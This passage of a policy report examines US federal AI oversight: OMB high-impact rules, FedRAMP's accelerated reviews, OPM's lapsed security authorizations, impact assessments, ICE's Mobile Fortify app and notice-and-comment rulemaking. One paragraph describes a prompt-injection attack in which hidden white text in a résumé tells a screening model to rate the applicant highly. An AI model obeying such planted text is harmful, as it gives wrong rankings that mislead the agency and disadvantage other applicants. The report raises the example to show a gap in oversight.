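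OPM's reading of M-25-21 is defensible, especially given OMB's footnote. An applicant whose résumé gets a full and independent human review loses little if the agency skips the minimum practices. But an agency that meets all of OPM's conditions is already checking the software's accuracy and documenting human review, so accepting the high-impact label would add less work. The exemption saves the most work for agencies that do the least checking, whose applicants most need the safeguards.

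### A fraud detector at the Small Business Administration

FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that, in a September 2026 advisory, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found that the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The agency's inventory also omitted a pilot it was running to detect fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The model could flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact, but managers told the inspector general's staff that it was not.

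OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, which supports the inspector general's view. The managers' best argument would be that a flag only starts an investigation and that investigators decide each case on the evidence. That argument might succeed if "principal basis" is read narrowly, but the agency would need to show how investigators use the flags. As a pilot, the project might have been exempt from the minimum practices anyway, but only if the Chief AI Officer had certified it and the agency had met the other conditions.

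The pilot was missing from the inventory, so outsiders could not have used the inventory to challenge its classification. GAO had separately recommended that the SBA establish procedures for meeting the inventory requirements. The SBA agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. The inspector general will close the recommendations once the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out.

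## Security authorization

An agency needs an authorization to operate before it runs any information system, whether or not it classifies the AI inside as high-impact. A chatbot that drafts routine emails needs one, and so does the SBA's fraud detector. An OMB circular requires the authorization, so the White House could loosen that procedure without Congress. Removing the underlying duty to keep systems secure would take an act of Congress, because that duty comes from statute.

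### From the security law to a signature

Congress passed the Federal Information Security Management Act in 2002 and updated it in 2014. Each agency must run a security program for its own systems and for those that contractors operate on its behalf, and its inspector general must evaluate the program every year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the government, explains how to secure an individual system in its risk management framework. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit* (2014) lists the framework's six steps. For the résumé software, they would go roughly like this:

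1. Staff categorize the system as low, moderate or high, according to the harm that would follow if intruders read its data, altered it or knocked the system offline.
2. They select security controls to match, such as encryption and two-factor login.
3. They put the controls in place and describe them in a security plan.
4. An assessor tests whether the controls work and reports the weaknesses.
5. A senior official reads the plan, the test results and a schedule for fixing the weaknesses, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The official's signature is the authorization to operate.
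6. Staff monitor the controls for as long as the system runs.

NIST has since added a preparatory step at the start of the authorization process. An authorization traditionally lasts three years, but OMB also lets agencies with good monitoring renew it on a rolling basis. The authorizing official can refuse to sign, which the independent reviewer of an AI impact assessment cannot do.

Security authorization protects confidentiality, integrity and availability. Only the right people should be able to read the data, nobody should improperly change it, and the system should work when staff need it. "Integrity" in this sense does not cover whether the software's conclusions are right. The assessor also does not consider whether the software disadvantages older applicants or whether the law allows the agency to use it. Those questions are addressed in the separate acceptance of AI risk under M-25-21.

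The two kinds of risk overlap. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a résumé that instructs the model to rate the applicant highly. This exploits a security weakness and produces a wrong ranking. Neither the security assessor nor the AI testers will look for it if each assumes the other will.

### FedRAMP and its backlog

Each agency used to vet cloud services on its own, and agencies sometimes read the same requirements differently. The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011 to end that duplication. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated the program in 2026, a cloud company pays an outside firm to assess its service. On the most common route, an agency that wants the service then does its own review and signs an authorization. FedRAMP's staff check the result and list the service in a public marketplace. Other agencies can reuse the review, but an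 official at each one still has to accept the risk.

The program became a bottleneck. FedRAMP (2025) said it was "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when final authorization took more than a year and sometimes almost two. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to authorize only 50 that year. A company new to the program had to find an agency to sponsor it and could expect the whole process to take two or three years. Companies also needed approval for significant changes to services agencies already used. That took four to 12 months, according to the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, and an AI company may replace its main model more often than that.

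The wait then fell sharply. In July 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported a typical review time of under five weeks, and by the end of September it had cut final review to under 30 days. These figures cover FedRAMP's own review, not the months a company spends preparing for it.

Automation had little to do with the improvement. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FedRAMP granted 131 authorizations through its older process, Rev5, and 13 through 20x. It sped up Rev5 by moving nearly all its staff onto the backlog. FedRAMP's board also let reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risk, "instead of FedRAMP trying to eliminate all risk". Adding staff alone would have made reviews faster without changing them, but the board's decision changed the review itself. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

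### FedRAMP 20x and the fast track for AI

A company applying through 20x does not need an agency sponsor, though outside assessors still take part. The company shows that it meets a set of "key security indicators", as far as possible with evidence that a computer can check, instead of writing long descriptions of its controls. For example, it might show that administrators use two-factor login by supplying the output of a script that inspects every administrator's account.

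A script can run every day, which partly answers the complaint that authorization assesses a system at one moment. A written description begins to go out of date as soon as someone approves it. But a script checks only for what its author thought to include, and the agency has to trust that the company ran it on the real system. Prosecutors have accused a former employee of Accenture, a consulting company, of hiding a cloud platform's flaws from assessors and telling colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. She has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter itself.

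In August 2025, the council of agency chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to put AI services first, and GSA announced a fast track the same month. To qualify, a service had to meet four main criteria:

- It gave federal workers access to a conversational AI engine for routine and repeated use.
- It was an enterprise-grade product that agencies wanted.
- It was on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, the government's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts.
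- Its provider could meet the requirements of the 20x pilot within two months of qualifying.

GSA's deputy administrator said 20x cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks". GSA also acknowledged that the focus on speed would affect FedRAMP's other projects.

FedRAMP fell behind its schedule. It had planned to finish a second pilot, for services at the moderate level, by the end of 2025 and to open 20x to the public by March 2026. Knox Systems, a company that sells FedRAMP services, says that FedRAMP admitted the prioritized AI services and a few other groups to the pilot and granted the first moderate authorizations on March 6, 2026. Six more providers had theirs by late April. The first moderate authorizations therefore came more than six months after the fast track opened. That doesn't show that any provider missed the two-month target, because the two months began only when a provider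 qualified.

FedRAMP's 20x process stopped being just a pilot with the publication of *Propelling Change* (2026) on June 25, 2026. FedRAMP now has a single set of rules for both processes and plans to update the rules every year. FedScoop reported that companies could adopt them from July 4 and must follow them from January 1, 2027. Classes A to D replace the low, moderate and high levels. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP now calls its authorizations "certifications". The new word is more accurate because the agency that uses a service still has to authorize it.

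FedRAMP planned to open 20x submissions between July and September 2026, but only for Classes A to C. It had not started a pilot for Class D, the highest class, when it published the rules, so the most sensitive cloud services still depended on Rev5. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

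### Faster checks and smaller checks

FedRAMP and GSA present these changes together as modernization. Some speed up the same checks, others reduce what gets checked, and at least one adds scrutiny.

| Change | Effect on time | Effect on scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Moving staff to the backlog | Shorter queue | None on the review itself |
| Putting AI services first | Faster for AI, slower for other projects | None on the review itself |
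| Automated evidence | Faster review | More frequent checks, mainly of things a machine can measure |
| No agency sponsor | No search for a sponsor | One fewer government review before approval |
| Final review of whether agencies have enough information | Faster review | Narrower question |
| Notice of significant changes instead of advance approval | No wait of several months | Agencies learn of the change but don't approve it first |
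| Smaller assessment scope | Less to document | Covers only what can directly affect customer information |
| New rules on finding vulnerabilities | More work for providers | Deeper and more frequent scanning |

The switch from approval to notice matters most for AI. If the vendor of the résumé software replaces its underlying model, the security settings may stay the same while the summaries change. Slow approvals gave the agency time to test the new model. Now the agency has to spot the notice and decide for itself whether to test again. But slow approvals also delayed security fixes, so an agency could spend months using a version with known flaws.

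The smaller scope excludes the company's other machines so that reviewers can look harder at the systems that hold federal data. This relies on attackers targeting those systems directly, but an intruder could enter through one of the excluded machines and work inward.

Much of this began before 2025. In its 2024 memorandum on FedRAMP, OMB told the program to let companies "deploy changes and fixes at their own pace", without advance approval for each one. It also required FedRAMP to be able to do rigorous reviews and to have the expertise to validate companies' security claims. The Trump administration has gone ahead with letting companies make changes without advance approval, while DOGE cut the staff who would review and validate their security. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had about two dozen employees left and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. FedRAMP named hiring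 and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk.

### Expired authorizations at OPM

OPM, which now advises other agencies on AI in hiring, let many of its own security authorizations lapse in the year before it discovered one of the most damaging thefts of federal data.

In the 2014 fiscal year, 21 of OPM's 47 major systems were due for authorization, and staff missed the deadline for 11 of them. The 11 included two systems belonging to the office that ran background investigations, one belonging to the inspector general's own office, and two support systems that hosted more than 65% of the systems OPM operated itself. The inspector general blamed managers who started late or hadn't budgeted for the work, and noted that they faced no consequences. In November 2014, the inspector general recommended that OPM consider shutting down the systems without valid authorizations. Michael Esser,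 who was in charge of the audits, told Congress in *OPM: Data Breach* (2015) that OPM had shut down none of them.

In June 2015, OPM revealed that intruders might have compromised the personal information of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber Intrusion into U.S. Office of Personnel Management* (2015). Later that month it reported a separate intrusion into its background investigation records. Those included forms where applicants for security clearances list their relatives, foreign contacts and past troubles.

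The evidence does not show that the missing authorizations let the intruders in. A Homeland Security official told the U.S. House of Representatives that the 4.2 million personnel records came from an Interior Department data center, which housed them for OPM. The background investigation records were on OPM's own network, and the office responsible for them owned two of the 11 systems, so some of those records were likely on systems Esser had listed. But Esser did not link the stolen files to particular systems on his list. When a House member asked him whether the weaknesses he had found led to the breach, he replied that he didn't know exactly how it had occurred.

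A shutdown in November 2014 might have limited the damage to the background investigation files, but it would have come too late to keep the intruders out. In the timeline reported by IAPP, they entered OPM's network in May 2014, six months before the inspector general suggested a shutdown. They took the personnel records from the Interior Department in December 2014 and remained active in OPM's network until January 2015. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told the House that she also had to consider retirees' benefits and employees' pay.

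OPM's chief information officer, Donna Seymour, argued at the same hearing that an authorization is "merely the documentation" of a system's security controls and how well they work. Her argument has some merit. Two-factor login cut off the intruders in January 2015, and OPM didn't need a new authorization to learn that it lacked this protection, because the inspector general had already warned that none of its 47 major applications required employees to log in with their government identity cards. Intruders also got into two OPM contractors, USIS and KeyPoint, that had valid authorizations. OPM had approved USIS's security plans and visited its site in May 2014, and USIS detected an attack the next month.

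*Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Security Assessment and Authorization* (2017), by the OPM Office of the Inspector General, states that a system without a valid authorization is much more likely to contain undetected weaknesses, though it is not necessarily insecure. In the auditors' experience, a thorough review "almost always identifies significant issues".

The same audit describes what happened when OPM put signing authorizations ahead of reviewing systems. In April 2015, Seymour's office extended every authorization that had expired or would expire by the end of the 2016 fiscal year, because OPM planned to move its systems to new data centers, a move it later canceled. The extensions halted the reviews, yet two months later Archuleta could tell the House that "All of our systems are now authorized". The inspector general did not accept the extensions, and in November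 2015 the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* reported up to 23 major systems without a valid authorization.

In 2016, OPM began an "authorization sprint" to catch up on 28 systems with expired approvals. It first meant to finish in 30 days, and staff eventually did authorization work on all 28. The main network hosted many of the other systems, but its security plan lacked information about hardware and software, and the assessors had too little time to test a system of that size. OPM knew of the problems and authorized the network for one year instead of three, explaining that it had wanted an initial level of compliance. The auditors concluded that the assessors hadn't had enough accurate information to judge the risks, so OPM had spent heavily on reviews that found less than they should have.

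House Republicans later blamed OPM's leaders for failing to maintain current authorizations and strong login requirements, according to CyberScoop's *'Failure of OPM's leadership' led to historic data breaches*. In 2019, a federal appeals court let employees' Privacy Act lawsuit against the agency proceed. Courthouse News reported the court's holding that if OPM had continued to operate after repeated warnings, as the employees alleged, that would be a "willful failure" to protect their data. The allegations had not been proven, but the decision gave agencies a reason to take such warnings seriously, which the inspector general's reports had not done.

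### The approval of a Microsoft cloud

OPM ran systems without completing their security reviews. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had spent almost five years reviewing a product, found serious problems and approved it anyway.

The product was Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of email and office services for sensitive government data. The Justice Department authorized it in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP for the final check. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data is encrypted as it moves between servers, and suggested that Microsoft start with its email service. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely provided that level of detail. Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data was encrypted and decrypted. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP still lacked the diagrams, and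 it ended the review in October 2023.

Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. FedRAMP's new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and examined other evidence. The team got through only two of the many services and found fundamental problems in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and fixed them. It reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reviewers explained in their summary that a refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High.

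Microsoft disputes much of this account. It says it supplied comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP requested diagrams without having a standard for them. Its representative in the talks compared the requests to a "rock fetching exercise", though he admitted that Microsoft's drawings always lacked something. According to a former reviewer, two assessment firms hired by Microsoft had privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed. One of them, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet.

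ProPublica reports that reviewers could not establish whether GCC High was safe, but it does not report that anyone broke into it. GCC, the cheaper version of the same cloud, is a clearer example of an approved service that failed to protect its users. FedRAMP had authorized it too, and in 2023 Chinese state-sponsored hackers stole emails from senior officials through it.

Critics of slow procedure can reasonably cite GCC High too. FedRAMP's rules let agencies use the product during the review, so the years of delay protected nobody and let the product spread. A firm refusal in 2020 would have affected far fewer agencies. AI tools could follow the same path if agencies build their daily work around a chatbot with provisional approval, because each new user makes the approval harder to withdraw.

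The GCC High case bears on FedRAMP's now narrower job, though it is not evidence that 20x fails, because FedRAMP approved GCC High under President Biden, before 20x existed. In a statement to ProPublica, GSA left it to agencies to judge whether a service is safe and said FedRAMP's job is to make sure they have enough information to do so. But agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, and the arrangement works only if the information is complete. The Justice Department learned from ProPublica's reporting in 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain its government cloud systems, despite the department's ban on such work by non-citizens. Microsoft has since ended the practice. It says it told department officials about the practice before 2020, but acknowledges that the written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers.

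## Impact assessments and testing before use

A security review can approve the résumé software without anyone finding out how often it misreads a résumé. For high-impact tools, the agency is supposed to use pre-deployment testing and an AI impact assessment to find out how often such errors occur.

### Testing before deployment

OMB requires testing that reflects "expected real-world outcomes" but leaves the method and the passing score to each agency. For the résumé software, staff could take 500 applications from a past hiring round, have two specialists agree on who met the minimum qualifications, and run the software on the same files. If 200 applicants were qualified and the software recognized 180 of them, it missed one in ten. That might be acceptable if hurried human reviewers miss as many. But if 15 of the 20 missed applicants were veterans, the overall miss rate would hide a serious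 flaw.

The size of the test matters too. If staff check 300 cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1% (dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, software that screens 100,000 applicants would misjudge about 1,000 of them. The test cases also have to resemble the real work. Good results with budget analysts are weak evidence that the software can screen nurses, whose résumés list licenses and clinical hours.

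If a vendor withholds its code, model and training data, staff still have to test the software from the outside. They could submit the same résumé in two layouts to see whether the summary changes. Having the vendor run the agency's test cases takes less work, but the agency has to trust that the vendor tested the version it sells. The vendor also sees the cases and could train its software on them. The software would then look accurate in the test but do worse in real use. OMB encourages agencies to check for this, and staff can guard against it by holding some cases back. They should also remove names and addresses before sending real résumés to a company.

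The vendor's secrecy interferes more with explaining errors than with detecting them. Staff can count the qualifications a tool misses without seeing its source code, but they need a set of correctly judged applications and time to compare the tool's answers with them. Buying a closed product is therefore a poor reason for an agency to skip testing.

A Lawfare article on immigration enforcement argues for early testing because independent testers can catch errors before staff build their decisions around the software, when mistakes are easier to correct. Testing can't catch every error, since job applicants, for example, may change how they write once they know that software reads their résumés. Agencies need monitoring to catch errors that arise later, but monitoring finds an error only after the software has made it about a real person.

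### The contents of an AI impact assessment

The agency makes its case for the tool in an AI impact assessment. OMB requires the assessment to include seven elements: purpose and benefit, data quality, potential impacts, a reassessment schedule, costs, independent review and signed acceptance of the risk.

To assess the AI's purpose and benefit, staff compare it with the agency's existing process. If a specialist now spends 15 minutes on each application, staff could measure how much time the AI's summaries save and whether the specialist still reaches the right result. The comparison might show that the agency doesn't need the AI. However, OMB accepts "qualitative analysis" in place of numbers, which allows agencies to make vague claims about efficiency.

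To assess data quality, staff summarize the data used to design, train, test and run the AI, and explain why it suits the purpose. They describe how the data was collected and prepared, and any information it contains about traits that civil rights law protects, such as race or age. An agency that buys a model may have to rely on the vendor's description. Agencies have also fallen short with data they could check more easily. In February 2024, GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had not ensured the reliability of the data behind an AI tool it used for cybersecurity.

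The section on potential impacts covers privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the agency's plans to reduce any harm. OMB also asks about the effects of *not* using the AI. Supporters of faster adoption have reason to like that requirement, because staff must weigh the harm from delay in the same document as the harm from errors. For the résumé software, staff could compare the harm from leaving a job vacant for another month with the number of qualified applicants the software would miss.

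The agency also has to schedule reassessments and say what it will do after a "significant modification", which OMB defines as a change that makes earlier evaluations or training misleading. That definition is awkward to apply to purchased AI because, when a vendor replaces the underlying model, staff can't tell whether the old evaluation has become misleading until they test the new model. A careful agency would rerun a short test after every replacement.

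The cost analysis covers direct costs and expected savings. OMB does not mention indirect costs, such as the time another office spends on appeals from rejected applicants, so the assessment can understate a tool's cost.

The independent reviewer works inside the agency, and OMB doesn't specify the reviewer's expertise or position, so the reviewer could report to the same manager as the project team. The review still provides some accountability because the official who accepts the risk sees the reviewer's comments and can't later claim to have been unaware of a warning. An inspector general can also find the warning in the file.

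Some agencies have struggled to complete even this internal review. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that after the April 2026 compliance deadline, NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Energy Department waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classified the tool as not high-impact and so did not need a waiver.

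Agencies do not have to publish the assessment, so officials may write more candidly about a tool's flaws. But outsiders can learn from the inventory only that an assessment exists, not whether it is any good. They could request the assessment under the Freedom of Information Act, though by then the tool may have been in use for months.

An assessment can also easily become a formality because OMB requires it before deployment, not before purchase. An official who finds a serious flaw after the agency has signed the contract and announced a launch date has to tell superiors that they may have wasted money, so it is easier to list the flaw, promise to monitor it and sign the assessment.

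OMB also tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance and, where possible, to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. This makes sense when two offices use the same software to fill the same kind of job, since a second full assessment would mostly repeat the first. But officials could stretch an old assessment to cover a use its writers never considered.

### The older privacy impact assessment

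The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to assess the effect on privacy before it develops or buys technology that handles information about identifiable people. Staff must explain what information they will collect and why, how they will use and secure it, with whom they will share it, and what opportunity people will have to decline. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the assessment.

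The privacy assessment overlaps with the AI assessment, but neither can replace the other. OMB says the AI assessment should refer to the privacy assessment where relevant.

| | AI impact assessment | Privacy impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Source | OMB memorandum | Act of Congress |
| Applies to | High-impact AI | Technology that handles personal information |
| Due | Before deployment | Before development or purchase |
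| Main concern | Whether the AI works and whom it may harm | What the agency does with personal data |
| Reviewer | Someone in the agency who was not involved in development | Chief information officer or equivalent |
| Publication | Not required | Required if practicable, with exceptions for security and sensitive information |

The privacy assessment is due earlier, while the agency can still choose a different product, and outsiders can usually read it. But staff can complete it without measuring how often the software is wrong. They could accurately describe where the agency stores résumés and who can open them, yet never mention that the software's summaries leave out military experience.

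Agencies have also had little guidance on how to write about AI in these documents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) drew on a panel of experts and compared OMB's guidance, as of January, with ten privacy challenges that agencies face when they use AI. It found that OMB had given direction on two of them, training the federal workforce and expanding the use of AI systems with privacy protections, but had not fully addressed the other eight.

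One of the eight was how to cover AI in a privacy impact assessment, including how to tell the public what the AI does with their personal information. For example, a job applicant might want to know whether the vendor can train its model on her résumé. Agencies also lacked guidance on auditing models that contain sensitive information, measuring effects on privacy, and making sure people who use government AI services understand what they are consenting to. Another gap was the trade-off between privacy and performance, since removing sensitive details from the data can make a model less accurate.

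The auditors compared OMB's guidance with the experts' list, so the finding does not show that agencies mishandled anyone's data. Some agencies may have solved these problems on their own. But staff under pressure to deploy quickly are likely to skip questions no one has told them to ask. GAO recommended that OMB give examples of known privacy risks and either issue guidance on the eight challenges or help agencies share what they have learned. OMB did not comment on the draft report.

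### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that immigration officers use to identify people by their faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app and runs the matching software, and officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), also part of DHS, use it in the field. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email in which ICE told officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

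An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second DHS database. According to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, a match can bring up the person's name, date of birth, family relationships, possible citizenship status and any possible visa overstay.

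#### The missing assessment

ICE says operational use of the app began on May 20, 2025, almost seven weeks after OMB issued M-25-21. The public learned of it on June 26, when the news site 404 Media reported the leaked email. DHS classified the app as high-impact, in line with OMB's list of such uses, which includes biometric identification by law enforcement.

The classification did not ensure that the safeguards were complete before officers used the app. In its *Mobile Fortify* entry in DHS's 2025 inventory, ICE marked pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment and independent review as "in-progress". It was also still working on monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe and an appeals process. ICE wrote that it would identify potential impacts during the assessment. DHS posted the inventory in January 2026, when officers had been using the app for eight months.

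ICE did report an authorization to operate, so the app had its security approval while the AI safeguards were still unfinished.

OMB gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document the minimum practices, so DHS could argue that it was still within the rules in January. That extra year makes sense for systems that agencies were already running when OMB issued the memorandum, but it is a weaker defense for an app launched afterwards, because OMB requires testing and an impact assessment "before deploying" high-impact AI. DHS also had reason to be careful. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reported that the department's inspector general had warned in early 2025 that without proper governance, its AI was more likely to infringe on people's safety and rights.

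DHS missed the April deadline for updating its inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that in July the department generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact uses. ICE may have finished its assessment of Mobile Fortify by then, but too late to inform the decision to launch the app or to fix it before officers began scanning faces.

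#### Testing and accuracy

ICE stated in its inventory entry that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the AI models behind the app. It said CBP owns and operates them, with technology from the company NEC, and referred readers to CBP's entry. One agency can reasonably test software for both, as long as the test covers both uses. But CBP uses the same matching systems at airports and border crossings, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Travelers there usually stand still in good light and carry a passport, while ICE officers photograph people on the street who may be moving, poorly lit or absent from the database.

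Results from a passport desk are also weak evidence of how the software will perform on the street, because searching for an unknown person creates more chances for error than checking one face against one passport photo. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That rate would be excellent at a passport desk, but an officer who scans someone with no photo in a database of 200 million would get about 200 false matches on average. Engineers can prevent most of these by requiring a closer resemblance before the app returns a name, but the app will then fail to recognize more people who are in the database. The error rate in this example is hypothetical, but Biometric Update reports that the real databases hold hundreds of millions of images.

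ICE could have tested the app even without access to the models. Officers could have photographed a few hundred volunteers outdoors, including some with no photo in the database, and counted how often the app returned a wrong name.

404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony about a woman whom officers detained during an immigration raid. The app returned two different names for her, and both were wrong. One case can't establish an error rate, but because the two names differed, the officers could have seen that something was wrong without knowing who she was.

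The error matters more because ICE has called the app's results a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. Even a correct match establishes only who someone is. The status the app reports depends on government records, which may be incomplete or out of date and may not show, for example, that someone recently became a citizen. Biometric Update reports that ICE officers have sometimes treated a match as definitive even when the person showed them proof of citizenship. If officers do that, the app's result determines the outcome in practice, and the person has little chance to correct it on the spot.

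*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) argues that Black migrants face more of the risk, because facial recognition has historically been less accurate on darker skin and because they are more exposed to surveillance. It takes an advocate's position, and describes officers using the app throughout a large enforcement campaign in Minnesota in early 2026. The older accuracy results may not apply to NEC's current software. Comparing the software's error rates across groups could settle the question, but OMB dropped the explicit requirement to do so when it replaced M-24-10.

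#### The privacy review

In February 2025, three months before the app's launch, ICE and CBP completed a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that DHS uses to decide whether a system needs fuller review. According to Biometric Update, the two agencies' privacy officers found that the app "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment" and a public notice about the records it creates. They also recorded that ICE does not let people decline a scan. CBP keeps every photograph and fingerprint for 15 years, even if the app finds no match or the person is a US citizen.

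The privacy officers thus identified the main concerns in time. But according to EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify FRT* (2025), ICE never conducted a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app. ICE instead relied on a May 2019 assessment of its Enforcement Integrated Database, which supports arrests and deportations.

Agencies may rely on an existing assessment if it already covers the new activity, so the officers' finding does not by itself prove that ICE broke the law. The dispute is over whether the 2019 assessment describes what Mobile Fortify does. Biometric Update says the assessment covers biometric data only for people already known to ICE. That appears to conflict with an email telling officers to scan people they do not know, who may include passersby who have never had contact with the immigration system. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’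 Faces on the Street* describes a video of officers stopping two young men on bicycles, one of whom says he was born in the United States.

DHS has assessed a phone app individually before. Its *Privacy Impact Assessment for CBP One* (February 2021) covers an app through which the public could use various CBP services. A public explanation is more important for Mobile Fortify, because the people scanned with it have no choice, unlike those who opened CBP One on their own phones.

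#### The department's defense

DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions about its inventory in January and July 2026, so its defense comes mainly from its own filings. In the inventory, ICE explains that officers in the field often have little information about a person and must search several systems. The app makes this faster, which ICE says supports immigration enforcement, criminal investigations and the protection of victims. DHS describes CBP as a technical service provider to ICE, and ICE maintains that its existing privacy documents are enough.

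The argument about speed has some merit, because a correct match could clear a wrongly stopped citizen in seconds, while a records check might mean hours in custody. But ICE gave no figures in the entry for time saved, people cleared or people misidentified. ICE would have had to support the claimed benefit in the impact assessment, and a field test could have shown how often the app delivers it. The division of labor with CBP is a weaker defense. CBP can answer for the matching software, but ICE decides whom to scan and what its officers do with the result.

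ICE has since planned to extend face scanning to local police. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, reports that potentially more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks a person's immigration status. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that ICE again appears to be relying on existing privacy documents. ICE's privacy office marked the new app's threshold analysis "sufficient currently" and approved the use of those documents for three years, unless ICE changes how it collects or uses personal information.

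## Notice and comment

Agencies classify, secure and assess their AI systems mostly out of public view. Notice and comment lets people outside the government object before a decision binds them, and it requires the agency to respond. It seldom applies to AI because agencies can buy or build most tools without changing a regulation. The difficult cases are those in which the software determines what people get.

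### The process and its exceptions

Congress set out the process in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. An agency that wants to issue, amend or repeal a binding rule normally takes four steps:

1. It publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority.
2. It invites written comments from anyone, often for 30 to 60 days.
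3. It considers the comments and responds to the significant ones.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation, usually at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court can strike it down if the agency skipped a required step or gave poor reasons.

An agency doesn't have to do what commenters want, but if a hospital points out that a proposed formula counts the same diagnosis twice, the agency has to fix the formula or explain why it is right. A judge may later read that explanation. An AI impact assessment usually stays in the agency's files, so the staff who write it face less pressure to answer objections.

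Lawyers call this process "informal" rulemaking. Formal rulemaking resembles a trial, and agencies rarely have to use it. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* cites hearings about peanut butter that took almost four months and produced 7,736 pages of transcript.

The APA exempts some subjects altogether, including military and foreign affairs, agency personnel, grants, benefits and contracts. An agency could therefore adopt résumé software without taking comments, since hiring is a personnel matter. Four other exceptions depend on the type of rule or the circumstances:

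- An interpretive rule explains what the agency thinks an existing law or regulation means.
- A policy statement tells the public how the agency plans to use its discretion, without binding anyone.
- A procedural rule covers the agency's own organization and practice, such as the format of an application. Some courts limit this exception to rules without a substantial impact on outsiders, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).
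- An agency can skip comment for "good cause" if the process would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

Courts read the good cause exception to notice and comment narrowly. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that courts consider comment "unnecessary" only when the agency has no discretion or the public has little or no interest in the rule. An agency that claims urgency usually has to document a threat to public health or welfare. A general wish to deploy AI sooner would probably not qualify.

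### When an algorithm becomes a rule

Under the APA, a rule is an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy, or that describes the agency's procedures. Buying software is not in itself a rule. If a benefits agency uses AI to summarize applicants' medical files but its employees still apply the existing eligibility standard, it has probably made no new rule. If it announces that everyone who scores below 40 will get ten hours of care a week, it has made one. That cutoff would be a rule whether the agency applied it with software or a paper worksheet.

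This definition is hard to apply to machine learning. A model trained on past cases can learn which claims to flag without anyone at the agency writing down a cutoff. It could change thousands of decisions even though no official stated a new policy, and the vendor's next version could change them again. Anyone challenging the model's use would have to persuade a court that the agency's decision to rely on it was itself a rule.

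### Arkansas's formula for home care

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* was an easier case because the state had adopted a formula with fixed results. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, paid for home attendants for the plaintiffs, who had severe physical disabilities. For about 17 years, nurses had used their own judgment to set each person's weekly hours of care, commonly up to 56. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into tiers, each with a set number of hours, and nurses could no longer adjust the result.

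The plaintiffs said their hours fell by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A case summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research service, lists the consequences they described: going without food, staying in soiled clothing, missing treatments and facing a greater risk of falls.

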